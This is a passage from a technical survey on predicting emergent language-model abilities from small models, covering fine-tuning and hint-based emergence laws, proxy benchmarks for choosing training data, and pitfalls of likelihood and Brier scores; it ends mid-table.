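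On tasks that every existing model fails, it is hard to beat the accuracy of predicting that the next model will fail too. Suppose the next model crosses the usable threshold on 2 of 20 such tasks. Predicting failure every time is right on 18 tasks but misses both crossings. A proxy that predicts one crossing, misses the other and raises three false alarms is right on only 16, but it may be more useful to someone worried about a dangerous ability. A forecaster should therefore report missed crossings and false alarms separately.

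## Fine-tuning small models to predict when prompting alone will work

When every small model fails a task, a forecaster can also train them on the task until some of them start to pass. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) use this to make forecasts in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tune weak models on different amounts of task data, measure how much each amount helps, and use the results to calculate how good a model must be to succeed with few-shot prompting alone.

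The method relies on a pattern in OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The pattern appears when the task scores of checkpoints from each model's pretraining are plotted against their pretraining loss. With few-shot prompting, the score stays near chance until the loss falls to a certain value, called the emergence point, and then climbs. After fine-tuning, the plot has the same shape, but the climb starts at a higher loss, so weaker models can do the task. Fine-tuning on more examples lets even weaker models succeed.

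Checkpoints of all three sizes followed the same curve, both before and after fine-tuning. A forecaster can therefore use checkpoints from one low-compute training run instead of a series of models.

Nobody knows exactly why fine-tuning moves the emergence point. On MMLU, adding five examples to the prompt barely moved it. Prefix tuning, which trains a short sequence of inputs and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged, didn't move it either. But even a very restricted change to the parameters (LoRA at its lowest setting) moved it about as far as full fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues can't tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up the learning of one it lacks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that transplanting learned attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model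 draws on, into an earlier checkpoint could make an ability appear there. This result may be related, since a little fine-tuning might supply the same missing patterns, but that is a guess.

### From fine-tuned scores to a forecast

1. Take six to nine checkpoints from one pretraining run, all of which fail the task with few-shot prompting.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on random subsets of the task's training data. The smallest useful subset is the one at which some checkpoint still beats chance, often a few hundred examples. Draw two subsets of each size, because the result depends on which examples they contain.
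3. Describe the scores for each subset size with a bent line, score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the pretraining loss, B is the floor, A is the slope and E is the emergence point.
4. Let the emergence point depend on the number of fine-tuning examples D, through the "emergence law" E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C. Fit A, B, k, a and C together to all the scores, with more weight on the small subsets.
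5. Set D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt. The law then gives the forecast emergence point for prompting alone.
6. Sample many sets of constants that fit the scores well, and take the middle 90% of their emergence points as the interval.

An optional extra constant raises the floor for fine-tuned models, because they learn shortcuts such as always giving the most common answer in the training set, which scores 2.6% on GSM8K.

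As an example with invented constants, suppose k = 0.0005, a = 3 and C = 1.80, with natural logarithms and losses in nats.

| Examples | Emergence point (loss in nats) |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.96 |
| 300 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 1.85 |
| 5 (the prompt) | 1.80 |

If the best small checkpoint has a loss of 1.88, the forecaster can observe only the first three rows. A straight line in log D through the rows for 300 and 1,000 examples misses the 5,000 row by only 0.05 nats. But at five examples it gives a loss of 1.65 instead of 1.80, so the forecast could call for a model with about four times the compute. The forecast depends heavily on the exponent a, which has to be estimated from the larger subsets.

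### Results on four benchmarks

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and compared its forecasts with the emergence points they found after adding the two larger sizes. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether English sentences are grammatical. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, even the probability of the correct answer jumped.

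They also refitted the law without some of the checkpoints or fine-tuning runs. The last column shows how many of these refits missed by more than 0.1 nats.

| Benchmark | Actual emergence point | Forecast | 90% interval | Longest lead in compute | Failed refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.984 | 2.006 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 times | 2 of 18 |
| MMLU | 1.814 | 1.855 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 times | 5 of 17 |
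| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.830 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 times | 10 of 18 |
| CoLA | 1.833 | 1.769 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 times | 9 of 18 |

All four main forecasts succeeded, but two of the four 90% intervals, those for MMLU and CoLA, missed the actual point, which suggests that the intervals are too narrow.

A tolerance of 0.1 nats is also wide compared with some of the leads. The paper gives losses for Meta's Llama 2 models, all trained on 2 trillion tokens: 1.75 at 7 billion parameters, 1.675 at 13 billion, 1.575 at 34 billion and 1.5 at 70 billion. At that rate, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats takes 2.3 to 2.6 times the compute. If OpenLLaMA's loss falls about as fast, a forecaster who guessed that the ability would appear right after the last checkpoint would also have succeeded on CommonsenseQA, and probably on CoLA.

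Snell and colleagues did not report this comparison. They tested the law against variants of itself, and a variant that used a power law in D instead of log D generally did worse. Setting D in step 5 anywhere from one example to nearly ten times the number in the prompt made little difference.

They measured the leads by dropping the latest checkpoints and checking whether the forecast still succeeded. On CommonsenseQA, dropping only the last checkpoint increased the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The lead on GSM8K is the longest at which any forecast succeeded, although a forecast that used one more checkpoint missed by 0.110.

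The choice of fine-tuning examples also mattered. Using only one of the two random draws at each subset size, the CommonsenseQA forecast missed by 1.56 nats, compared with 0.04 using only the other. An error of 1.56 nats is easy to spot, because it puts the emergence point at a loss that no model could reach or that even very weak models have already passed. The MMLU forecast from the draw that caused the larger error missed by 0.24 nats, which a forecaster might not notice.

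### What the tests leave out

Larger OpenLLaMA models could already do all four tasks. The law gives an emergence point for any task, even one that larger models will never do. Snell and colleagues did not test it on such a task, so their results don't show how often it predicts emergence that never happens.

An emergence point marks only where the score starts to rise from its floor. On GSM8K, three of the small checkpoints were past it but still scored below 3%. Scores may not become usable until well beyond that point. The researchers chose the bent line to locate the start of the rise, accepting that it might describe the rest of the curve poorly.

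MMLU has no official training set, so the models were fine-tuned on its test questions and scored on its validation questions. This doesn't leak the scored answers, but the models did practise on questions of the same kind. Someone forecasting a dangerous ability would need a similar supply of solved examples, which may not exist or may be risky to collect.

Snell and colleagues chose the law's form because it fit the data, and it has no derivation. Step 5 treats five examples in a prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning on five examples, but in their own MMLU experiment, prompting and fine-tuning had quite different effects.

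The 90% intervals leave out differences between pretraining runs, because all the fitted checkpoints come from one run. Zhao and colleagues' retrained copies showed how large these differences can be, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that runs also differ in how early in training an ability appears. If the one small run happens to learn an ability late, the forecast could therefore be too late as well.

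Lower pretraining loss doesn't always make a model better after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that, after instruction tuning, OLMo-1B did over 2% worse on several benchmarks if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. The OpenLLaMA checkpoints were trained on at most about 330 tokens per parameter, compared with well over 1,000 for OLMo-1B, so this may not have affected these forecasts. It could matter for very small models trained on huge amounts of text.

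Berti and colleagues criticise the method mainly for its short lead and unexplained mechanism. Snell and colleagues also call the lead short, and contrast it with the thousandfold lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on abilities that smaller models already had.

### Training data and a harder task

Snell and colleagues also tested whether the law could help choose between two sets of training data. The second version of OpenLLaMA was trained on a different mixture of text from the first, so the researchers couldn't compare the two pretraining losses and instead measured both series on held-out text from C4. Using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they predicted that emergence on MMLU would occur at a loss of 2.254 for the first version and 2.311 for the second. The actual points were 2.226 and 2.318, so they correctly predicted that the second version would learn the task earlier. The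 test covered only one pair of datasets, and Lourie and colleagues found that the text used to measure loss can change such comparisons.

The other trial was a real forecast on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Llama 2 models solved 0.04% of them at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.16% at 70 billion. After fine-tuning all three, the researchers predicted that emergence would occur about 0.15 nats of loss beyond the largest model. Using the Llama 2 losses, they converted this to about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty widened the interval to between 225 and 830 billion.

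Checking the forecast requires a larger model trained on the same data. A 325-billion-parameter model trained on the same 2 trillion tokens would use 4.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, so the forecast extrapolates further than any in the benchmark tests. The fit also uses only three model sizes, the minimum needed to locate a bend. The experiment does show that fine-tuning moves the emergence point on a harder task and in larger models.

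*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applies the method to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. It fits an emergence law to fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B and concludes that small models' scores may allow predictions for larger ones. However, the two models come from different developers, so they differ in many ways besides scale.

### Hints in place of fine-tuning

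Fine-tuning is one way to make a task easier for a weak model by an adjustable amount. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the model unchanged and adjust how much help it gets. They show it the first part of a worked solution, show it the solution with some words masked, or add a stronger model's token scores to its own at every step. They then fit

score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

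where σ is the logistic function, C is the logarithm of training compute or parameter count, and H is the amount of help. F and B set the floor, A sets the ceiling, and the β's are constants. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original task. This avoids the doubtful step in Snell and colleagues' method, because zero help is exactly the original test. It also forecasts a score, which a forecaster can compare with the usable threshold.

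The main test used Delphi, an open series of models trained with increasing amounts of compute. When fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the law forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An S-curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. The law's forecast spanned a thousandfold increase in compute, compared with about fourfold for fine-tuning.

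This result relied on a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reference solution in its prompt, which had to tokenize text the same way as the Delphi models. The forecasts also needed several training runs at most sizes. With one run per size, the average error over nine fits rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

Across Delphi and four families of released models, averaging the forecasts from the two kinds of partial solution gave a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the S-curve. The S-curve is easy to beat when the small models all score near zero. In one case it predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%. All these forecasts were retrospective, since the larger models already existed.

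### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Snell and colleagues forecast how well a larger pretrained model will perform with a few-shot prompt. Developers now usually add fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (RL), which for mathematics and code rewards the model when its answer passes a check. A forecaster interested in the released model needs to predict its score after this training.

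RL can also move the emergence point. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to checkpoints along the way. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the GSM8K score from about 2%, no better than always giving the most common answer, to about 18%. RL failed on some random seeds at checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, and the reported scores come from the runs that worked.

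On the harder MATH problems, a model four times as large started with a higher score but gained no more from RL. Pretraining the small model on an additional 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text substantially increased its gain. An RL version of the emergence law would therefore need to include the kind of pretraining text as well as the loss. Bansal and colleagues did not fit such a law, but they found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

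The score after ordinary fine-tuning is a less reliable guide. In one set of experiments in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik et al., 2025), it explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL. Repeating the same fine-tuning examples many times raised the fine-tuned score but could leave the model worse after RL. Loss on held-out worked solutions and pass@k at a large k were both better predictors of the score after RL.

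For coding agents, *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) skips the extra training. The method replays a stronger agent's successful attempt at a task and finds the first edit after which the tests pass. It then measures how much probability a pretrained model gives that edit, whether the model can tell it apart from failed edits, and whether the model can write a working edit itself. These measurements ranked ten pretrained models in nearly the same order as their finished versions on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, with rank correlations from 0.90 to 0.99. The method needs an agent that can already do the task, and it compares existing models but doesn't predict how well a larger one will do.

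## Using small models to choose training data and recipes

Before a large training run, a developer may have 25 candidate datasets, or several ways to set the learning rate and arrange the layers, but only enough compute to try each on small models. The developer just needs to predict which candidate will score highest at full size. This is easier than predicting the score itself, because an error that raises every candidate's predicted score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. Snell and colleagues made one such forecast when they compared two versions of OpenLLaMA's training data, but one comparison isn't enough to tell how often a method is right.

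### Decision accuracy

Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of candidates that the small models rank in the same order as the full-size models. With n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and guessing gets half of them right. In this made-up example, a developer trains a small and a full-size model on each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Small model's score | Full-size model's score |
|---|---|---|
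| A | 31% | 52% |
| B | 33% | 55% |
| C | 34% | 51% |
| D | 36% | 60% |

The small models rank four of the six pairs correctly, a decision accuracy of 67%. They wrongly put C ahead of both A and B, but the developer would still choose D, the best dataset. A proxy that ranked the datasets B, D, A, C would get five pairs right (83%), but the developer would choose B and lose 5 points at full size. Decision accuracy counts every pair equally, so a developer who will use only the top-ranked dataset should also check how often the proxy ranks the best one first.

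### What DataDecide found

Measuring decision accuracy requires training the full-size model on every dataset, including the bad ones, which developers normally can't afford. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, did this with a full-size model of only 1 billion parameters. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each combination. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The datasets included well-known collections of web text such as C4, mixtures of these collections, and versions that left out computer code or kept only the pages a quality filter rated highest.

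The accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models, averaged over the three seeds, determined the correct order of each of the 300 dataset pairs. Ranking the datasets by the 150-million-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks got about 80% of the pairs right. Training one of these smaller models takes about 2% of the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model.

The compute needed to rank the datasets well depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC-Easy, even models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target ranked them fairly well. HellaSwag required far more compute. On BoolQ, ranking accuracy stayed near 50% until the researchers used partly trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves, which doesn't help someone trying to avoid training those models.

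The researchers then still predicted the large models' accuracy, but from the average probability the small models gave to the correct answer, corrected for length, instead of from the small models' accuracy. Decision accuracy rose above 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, with 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on a billion tokens. Small models almost never write a working program, so ranking the datasets by their pass rates on the programming tests had been little better than chance.

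Likelihood didn't help everywhere. On GSM8K and MATH, decision accuracy stayed near chance with either kind of score. On about half of the ten multiple-choice benchmarks, plain accuracy did as well as likelihood at every size. Accuracy also tended to overtake likelihood once the small models used more than about a tenth of the target's compute (about 300 million parameters and up in this collection). In that range, the likelihood ranking sometimes got worse as the models grew.

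One clue to the reason is that, in small models, the total probability of all the options, including the wrong ones, worked about as well as the probability of the correct one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may measure how much a model has read about the subject. Among tiny models, that may be the main difference between datasets. Larger models have all read something about the subject, so it matters more whether they can tell the right option from the wrong ones, which the total doesn't measure.

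Fitting a curve to results from models of several sizes and extending it to the target model gave no more correct decisions between datasets than ranking them at one size with the same compute. The researchers tried eight kinds of curve, six that forecast the loss and then accuracy from it, and two that forecast accuracy directly from the scale of training. The better ones missed the target's accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Patel and colleagues later used the same models to test their token-level measures against rBridge.

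These results are for a target model that is tiny by current standards, and every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter. DataDecide can't show whether the best dataset at 1 billion parameters would still be best at 100 billion.

### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

A benchmark is useful for comparing datasets if they lead to clearly different scores and if the same dataset gives nearly the same score every time. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this into a ratio:

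- Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. The models differ in their training data but use about the same compute.
- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by their average.

If scores range from 40% to 50%, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 20 when the last checkpoints vary by 0.5 points and about 5 when they vary by 2 points. Across benchmarks, this ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone explained little. The signal depends only on the best and worst models, so one very bad dataset could inflate it, but many other measures of spread gave similar results.

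Measuring noise from checkpoints takes almost no extra compute, because the developer has already trained the model. Heineman and colleagues tested this method by training 20 models with 1 billion parameters, half with different random starting points and half with the training text in a different order. The benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models were mostly the ones whose scores also varied between the last checkpoints of a single run.

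They also compared pass/fail scores with bits per byte on the correct answers. This table shows how often DataDecide's 150-million-parameter models ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models:

| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, pass/fail score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73% | 73% |
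| HumanEval | 74% | 96% |
| MBPP | 68% | 95% |
| MATH | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 46% | 77% |

The results for MATH and GSM8K differ from those in DataDecide, where mathematics stayed near chance, because the two studies predict different targets. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same score at both model sizes, so the 90% for MATH means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones. DataDecide also got above 80% on mathematics when the target was changed to likelihood. Neither figure shows that the dataset with the better likelihood leads to more correct answers, so a developer who wants the large model to solve more problems can't rely on either.

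Removing noisy subjects can help too. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over using all 57. The researchers suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of bad questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About 7 would overlap by chance, so this is weak evidence.

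Averaging each model's last few checkpoints is another way to reduce noise with little extra compute. It raised decision accuracy from 92.4% to 94.0% on HellaSwag but lowered it from 79.9% to 79.0% on SIQA.

Open model projects now use tests like these. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes computing the same ratio from the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and from ten outside models of similar compute. The team then replaced its 1,000-question samples with full test sets where it could. It dropped BoolQ because models usually swung between the more common answer and the less common one. In a later stage of training, it also excluded CruxEval, a test of predicting what code will do, from its average score. The team considered the skill important but found the scores too noisy to combine with the others.

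*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a simpler filter for choosing benchmarks to compare versions of a web-text collection. The team kept benchmarks on which small models' scores varied little between runs on different samples of the same data, rose steadily during training and were above the guess rate. They then trained two models on each version, with different samples and seeds, and compared the average scores. Requiring scores above the guess rate is sensible for finding a clear signal, but it removes every task that the small models can't do yet, so the comparison gives a developer no direct information about abilities that appear only in the large model.

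### Choosing a different task as the proxy

For those abilities, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, propose measuring small models on other tasks that they can already do. To measure how relevant a candidate task is, they compare how several models differ on it with how the same models differ on the target task. Berti and colleagues list six test sets that Zhang and colleagues analysed, most of them in Chinese, including reading comprehension, sentence inference and CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. They report that early scores on such tasks can reliably predict what larger models will do later.

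Suppose four existing large models score 10%, 25%, 40% and 60% on the target task. On a sentence-inference test, they score 55%, 60%, 66% and 75%, so all six pairs of models rank in the same order as on the target task. On an idiom test, they score 70%, 62%, 71% and 64%, and only three pairs rank in the same order. The developer would choose sentence inference as the proxy and compare the datasets by small models' scores on it.

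With only four models, though, an unrelated test has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them all correctly. A developer who tried 48 unrelated tests would find two perfect matches on average. Using more models would reduce this risk, as would checking the chosen test on models that weren't used to choose it.

A correlation can also reflect general model quality. Larger and better-trained models do better on almost everything, so nearly any test could predict the target across a mixed group of models. The same test may not distinguish two datasets of equal size when one has more of the text that the target task needs. The method also needs some models that can already do the target task, because if every model scores zero, there are no differences to match.

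### Can tiny models settle questions about design?

Earlier surveys had concluded that scaling laws fitted to models with fewer than 100 million parameters are unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues ask whether the models' size is the cause. They suspected poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the model's parameters).

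The researchers trained about 3,800 models at seven sizes, from 4 to 268 million parameters, on the same collection of educational web pages. Each run used a random combination of learning rate, batch size and five other settings. They fitted the law for pretraining loss to the best runs at 4 to 34 million parameters, used the next two sizes to guide their choices, and kept the largest size for the final test.

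Small models were much harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four combinations therefore has a 72% chance of missing that range at the smaller size, against 27% at the larger size. With 16 combinations, the chances are 27% and 0.5%. If two designs each get four runs at 4 million parameters, one may win only because its settings were luckier.

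Most other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. But lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the largest models by 98%, though the law was recognisable without it.

Lourie and colleagues explain the tuning problem with the effective number of hyperparameters, which is the number of independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably affects the loss near its best value. This number falls to about one in larger models. In an idealised case without random noise between runs, if it takes 100 runs to get within a certain distance of the best loss when the number is two, it takes about 14 when the number is one and nearly 860 when it is three.

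They then tried the approach on where to place normalization layers, a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. These layers keep the numbers inside a network in a range that makes training stable. The original transformer, the design behind most language models, placed them after each block of computation (post-norm), and later models moved them before it (pre-norm). The researchers trained models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using 128 runs per size for pre-norm and up to 512 for post-norm because it was harder to tune. A run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million, so by this count the comparison took about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion.

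Before comparing the designs, they checked four things:

- whether the best scores from the random search had the distribution expected near an optimum;
- whether tuning got easier with size;
- whether models with the same pretraining loss got similar benchmark scores, whichever design they used;
- whether a law fitted to the two smaller sizes predicted the loss at 134 million parameters.

Pre-norm passed all four easily. Post-norm passed less cleanly, and many of its runs got stuck at a worse loss at the largest size. Pre-norm also reached a lower loss for the same compute across the sizes tested, so the researchers chose it. That choice agrees with the accepted answer.

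The extrapolated curves were less clear. When the researchers let each design have its own L₀, the loss that would remain at any size, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm beyond the tested sizes. When they assumed the same L₀ for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. They trusted the comparison at sizes near those tested because estimates of L₀ vary so much between samples. That is reasonable, but they already knew which design had won in practice. A stronger test would predict the answer to a design question that nobody had settled, then check it with a large run.

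Lourie and colleagues conclude that small experiments can guide model design if researchers tune thoroughly and don't rely on extrapolation alone, but they exclude the choice of training data. When the data is fixed, models with equal pretraining loss tend to have equal abilities, so a design that lowers the loss is better. This relationship doesn't hold when the data changes, and they expect small experiments to have limited power to predict the effects of such changes.

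DataDecide gives more encouraging results for choosing data, but it doesn't contradict the findings above. Magnusson and colleagues ranked datasets by benchmark results, so they didn't need to rely on the link between pretraining loss and ability. Their 150-million-parameter models ranked 80% of dataset pairs correctly, but the target model was only about eight times larger.

### When the ranking reverses

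A ranking can change with model size because one candidate really does improve faster. Suppose the loss on a fixed set of benchmark answers follows 2.2 + 0.8N^(−0.3) for models trained on dataset A and 2.0 + 1.1N^(−0.3) for models trained on dataset B, where N is the number of parameters in hundreds of millions. The loss falls faster with size for dataset B, so B is worse than A for small models but better for large ones.

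| Parameters | Loss with A | Loss with B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.80 | 4.20 | 0.40 |
| 100 million | 3.00 | 3.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 billion | 2.60 | 2.55 | −0.05 |
| 10 billion | 2.40 | 2.28 | −0.12 |

A developer who stops at 100 million parameters will choose A, but B will be better at any size above about 390 million. The developer could anticipate this from how quickly A's lead shrinks. If both datasets had the same remaining loss, the lead would halve with each tenfold increase in size, from 0.40 to 0.20, but it falls to 0.10. To notice this, the developer would need to measure at least two well-separated sizes, and random variation must be small compared with the lead.

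Random variation can also make rankings appear to reverse when they haven't. In DataDecide, the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seeds had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most benchmarks. If one dataset is truly 1 point better than another and the standard deviation is 2 points, comparing one run of each gives the right order 64% of the time. Averaging three runs of each raises this to 73%, and reaching 95% takes about 22 runs of each.

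The full-size ranking is noisy too. Magnusson and colleagues averaged three runs of each target model, so for pairs this close, even a proxy that always gave the true order would agree with their ranking only 73% of the time. So some of the pairs counted as errors are probably ties. Magnusson and colleagues also saw the datasets' curves cross often but found it hard to separate real crossings from noise.

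Rankings can also reverse when training settings stay the same as model size grows. DataDecide's models used a learning rate of 0.014 at 4 million parameters and 0.0021 at 1 billion, while the batch grew from 32 to 704 text sequences. If a developer kept the small model's learning rate at full size, training might go badly for every candidate. The winner could then be the design that best tolerates a bad learning rate, which might not be the best design with a good one. The developer can check for this directly by retuning the two leading candidates at an intermediate size. If their order changes, the earlier ranking mostly reflected the settings.

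Developers can keep the compute for these checks manageable by dropping weak candidates along the way. At DataDecide's sizes, training 150-million-parameter models on all 25 datasets takes about half as much compute as one target run. Training 300-million-parameter models on the best five would add about 40% of a target run. With two model sizes for each of those five datasets, the developer could see whether the leader's advantage was growing or shrinking, using less compute than one target run.

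## When likelihood scores mislead

In DataDecide, likelihood ranked datasets better than accuracy did among tiny models, but often worse among larger ones. Forecasters who rely on likelihood to predict a jump in task performance can make bigger mistakes, because the score can stay flat until the jump or improve while the model learns nothing about the task.

### Jumps in the continuous score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They followed three of these models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, through training and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the pretraining loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese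 counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed.

To check whether pass/fail scoring caused the flat stretch, Du and colleagues rescored the MMLU and C-Eval checkpoints by the probability of the correct option. That score was also flat at first and began to rise at the same loss. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern in the OpenLLaMA checkpoints on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, using a log-probability score with five or six solved examples in the prompt. Because two unrelated model series jumped on a continuous score, pass/fail scoring can't fully explain the flat stretch.

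A shortage of questions can't explain the flat line on MMLU either. Its test has 14,042 questions, roughly enough to detect a model that knows one answer in a hundred and guesses the rest. The argument is weaker for C-Eval, because Du and colleagues used only 1,346 questions, and a model that knew one answer in thirty could still appear to be guessing on all of them.

Scores on RACE, a reading test with a prompt format similar to MMLU's, improved from the start, so the format alone doesn't produce a flat line. This weakens the argument that the metric causes the jumps through its use of answer letters, which small models handle badly. Du and colleagues suggest instead that MMLU and C-Eval are harder because they need knowledge from school, university and professional exams.

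When a proxy is flat, a forecaster has no curve to extend. The forecaster can score the full text of the answers instead of just their letters, or make the task easier through fine-tuning or hints until some small models start to pass. They can also look for a loss at which similar tasks take off. All four of Du and colleagues' late tasks took off near 2.2, but the OpenLLaMA checkpoints took off at 1.98 on GSM8K and 1.81 on MMLU. At the rate Llama 2's loss fell, going from 1.98 to 1.81 takes four to five times the compute. Du and colleagues also warn that losses measured on different training texts aren't comparable, so 2.2 applies only to their models.

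### Brier scores that improve without progress

Suppose a small model gives 75% to one wrong option on a four-option question and 25% to the correct one. Its Brier score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. A larger model gives 25% to each option and scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The score improves by a third because the larger model is no longer confident in a wrong answer, but both models give the correct option 25%.

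Du and colleagues give a more extreme example with two models whose answers don't depend on the question. One always answers "A" with full confidence, and the other always gives 25% to each letter. If each letter is correct equally often, both are right a quarter of the time, but the first has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75. A series of models that moved gradually from the first behavior to the second would show a smooth improvement in Brier score without gaining any knowledge. The paper's own checkpoints showed a similar pattern on MMLU and C-Eval. Their Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but it didn't fall below 0.75 until then.

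Du and colleagues used this to respond to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, in which LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that the published scores are divided by the number of options, because the smallest model's score would otherwise be implausibly good. If so, giving each option equal probability would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five. Only the largest model beats those scores, so the jumps would remain. The assumption fits the *Mirage* paper's formula for two outcomes, which also gives 0.25 for equal probabilities, but Du and colleagues didn't confirm it for the other tasks.

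The Brier score can mislead when models have not yet risen above chance on a task. Krajewski and colleagues found that it tracked accuracy closely, but their models were already above chance on the tasks they tested.

The remedy is to draw a guessing line on the chart at (k − 1)/k, the Brier score for spreading probability evenly over k options. If the correct answers are evenly distributed over the letters, a model that ignores the question can't beat this line, so a better score is evidence of knowledge. Du and colleagues go further and say that no improvement on the wrong side of the line should count, which is too strict. With four options, a model that knows 10% of the answers and is fully confident in a random letter on the rest gets 32.5% right, yet its Brier score is 1.35, worse than the line at 0.75. The Brier score can't distinguish this model from one that knows nothing but is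 slightly less confident. The average probability of the correct option can, because it stays at 25% for every model that ignores the question, however confident the model is.

### Opposite trends that cancel out

A flat average can also hide real changes, if a model gets better at some questions while it gets worse at others. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for this in 56 open models from nearly 20 families, trained with roughly 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ operations. They scored each answer by

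−(p − 1)²

where p is the correct option's share of the probability on all the options. A score of 0 is perfect, and an even spread over four options gives −0.56. They chose it over the ordinary Brier score because they saw no reason why one way of spreading probability over the wrong options should count as better than another.

Wu and Lo then sorted the 14,042 MMLU questions by the average score that smaller models (those trained with less compute than the point where accuracy takes off) got on each one, and split the list into ten equal groups. On the hardest questions, scores got worse with scale and then improved, in a U shape. On the easiest, scores improved, got worse and then improved steadily. These trends roughly offset each other in smaller models, so the overall score barely moved. It began to climb at about the compute where scores on the easiest questions started improving again.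 They saw similar patterns on five BIG-Bench tasks, including arithmetic and questions in Persian, though the pattern was mild on one of them.

A proposed explanation for the hard questions is that a small model first learns an easier task that resembles the real one. One MMLU question asks where heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is "cold to hot without external energy". On average, the smaller models gave this answer a probability of 18%, the lowest of the four options, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned the physics but ignores the negation does worse than one that guesses. However, the models also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever", which ignoring the negation doesn't explain.

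For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest a link to deep double descent, a pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They illustrate both trends with questions answered by three Pythia models that had the same training data. The figures are the correct option's share:

| Question | Group | 70 million parameters | 160 million | 1 billion |
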